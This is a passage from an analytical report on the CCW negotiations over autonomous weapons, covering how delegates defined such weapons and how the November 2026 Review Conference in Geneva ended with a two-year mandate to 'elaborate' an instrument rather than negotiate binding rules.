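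States' desire for freedom of action only partly explains the outcome of the negotiations. Delegates defined an autonomous weapon by its capabilities and rejected proposals to define it by its purpose or primary function. A definition by purpose would have suited armies, because a government could have exempted a weapon by declaring that it was designed for something else. Singapore's concern about air defence was also a serious technical point, whatever interest Singapore may have in such systems. Under a consensus rule, a small group of determined states can also weaken a text that most others like.

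The second explanation still fits the deletions better. Legal expertise seems to have mattered mostly because it determined which arguments counted. Governments that want fewer limits can say that existing law is enough, and those that want more can cite Article 57. Human-factors researchers have no comparable treaty rule on automation bias to cite, so addressing their concern depends on states being willing to add something new.

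### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group's report went to the CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years and opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the conference launch negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that the group should remain a forum for discussion.

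Support for binding rules was broad. Human Rights Watch counted 70 of the 128 CCW parties in favour of moving to negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority, whereas a single objection can stop a decision in the CCW.

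InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that the conference was due to finish on Friday 20 November but ended after four o'clock the next morning. Delegates had spent hours that night arguing over a few words, and some formal meetings had been cancelled earlier because of Russian objections about procedure. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The parties settled on a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, and a binding protocol remains one of the options.

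The group now has to produce an instrument rather than only discuss one, so Russia got less than it had asked for. But Russia, the United States and Israel avoided any commitment to binding rules, and each can still block a protocol in 2028. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for deliberation would not resolve the remaining disputes.

WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu stressed that the path to one was still open, and regretted that the disputes over procedure had kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the existing convention.

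The ICRC was more critical. In a statement quoted by Anews, it regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. It again called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. One diplomat whose country wants new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

Some observers and former military officials now want states to be ready for talks outside the CCW, InfoCom reports. Most states took that route in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. A treaty negotiated there could include the ICRC's two prohibitions because the states that oppose them would not have a veto, but those states would probably not join. Within the CCW, experts have another chance to influence the text over the next two years. The United Kingdom had asked in September that any future process continue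 to draw on legal, military and technical expertise, the three fields named in the 2023 mandate.
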